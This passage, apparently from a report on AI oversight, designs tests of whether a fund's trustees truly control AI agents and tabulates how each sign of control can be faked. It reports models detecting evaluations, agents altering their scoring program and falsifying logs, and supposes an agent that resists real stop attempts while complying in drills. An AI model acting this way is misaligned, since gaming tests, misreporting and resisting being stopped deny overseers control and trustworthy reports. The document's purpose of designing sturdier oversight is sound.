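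The fund should also weight planted errors by the harm they would do. Suppose trustees catch 18 of 20 errors that would cost €10,000 each, but only one of five that would cost €1 million each. They have caught 76% of the errors, but those errors account for only 23% of the potential loss. Decoys are less of a problem here than with refusals, because the tester chooses the errors.

### When agents recognise a test

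Drills that test the agents' own behaviour are becoming less reliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models that can detect when they are being evaluated can behave differently in tests than in real use, and leading models are starting to show this ability reliably in experiments. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model, described more signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

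Suppose an agent would resist every real attempt to stop it, but complies whenever it recognises a drill:

| Chance of recognising each drill | Chance of passing 20 drills | Drills needed for a 95% chance of exposing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About one in a million | 5 |
| 90% | 12% | 29 |
| 99% | 82% | About 300 |

Twenty successful drills are good evidence if the agent often fails to recognise drills, but almost useless if it nearly always recognises them. Planted-error tests of the trustees are less vulnerable to this problem, because an agent that recognises the test can affect the result only by warning the trustees or altering the file.

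The fund can reduce the problem by refusing real proposals at unpredictable times. The agent then has no artificial situation to recognise, although it may notice that little is at stake. A better safeguard is a bank that won't transfer shares without the trustees' approval, since it would stop a sale even if the agent attempted one. The results should also come from the bank's records rather than the agent's logs. *Who Can Say No?* reports that in July 2026 agents under evaluation altered the program scoring them and falsified their own activity logs.

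### Measures and safeguards

In this table, the difficulty of faking a sign is low if it takes little more than an afternoon's work, and high if it takes nearly as much work as establishing real authority. The ratings are rough judgments, and several would be lower for an agent that could recognise every test.

| Criterion | Best measure | Who can fake it | Cost of faking | Best safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
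| Outcomes depend on the trustees' choices | How much refusals rise when a file contains a fact the trustees called decisive | Reviewers who recognise the test files | Medium | Hide paired files in ordinary work |
| Working veto | Share of refused sales that still have not happened a month later | Agents that recognise drills | Low | Refuse real sales and have the bank enforce the refusals |
| Independent information | How often a check is wrong when the agents are wrong | An organisation that picks favourable cases | Medium | Have an outsider pick the cases and trace each source |
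| Understanding | Correct answers about consequences that the file does not state | An organisation that leaks the questions, or agents that coach trustees | Low | Keep questions secret and pick trustees and proposals at random |
| Preferences of their own | Change in aims compared with similar boards that have no agents | Trustees who repeat old answers to seem consistent | Low | Compare their choices as well as their stated aims |
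| Capacity to review | Share of planted errors caught, weighted by harm | An organisation that plants easy errors | Low | Let outside testers choose the errors and the dates |
| Control of ends and means | Share of past decisions that change when the trustees change their aims | Agents that follow the aims only in reruns | Medium | Compare reruns with live decisions |
| Ability to replace the agents | Time and cost of a surprise switch to other agents | Staff who learn the date and prepare | High | Keep the date secret and include rare tasks |
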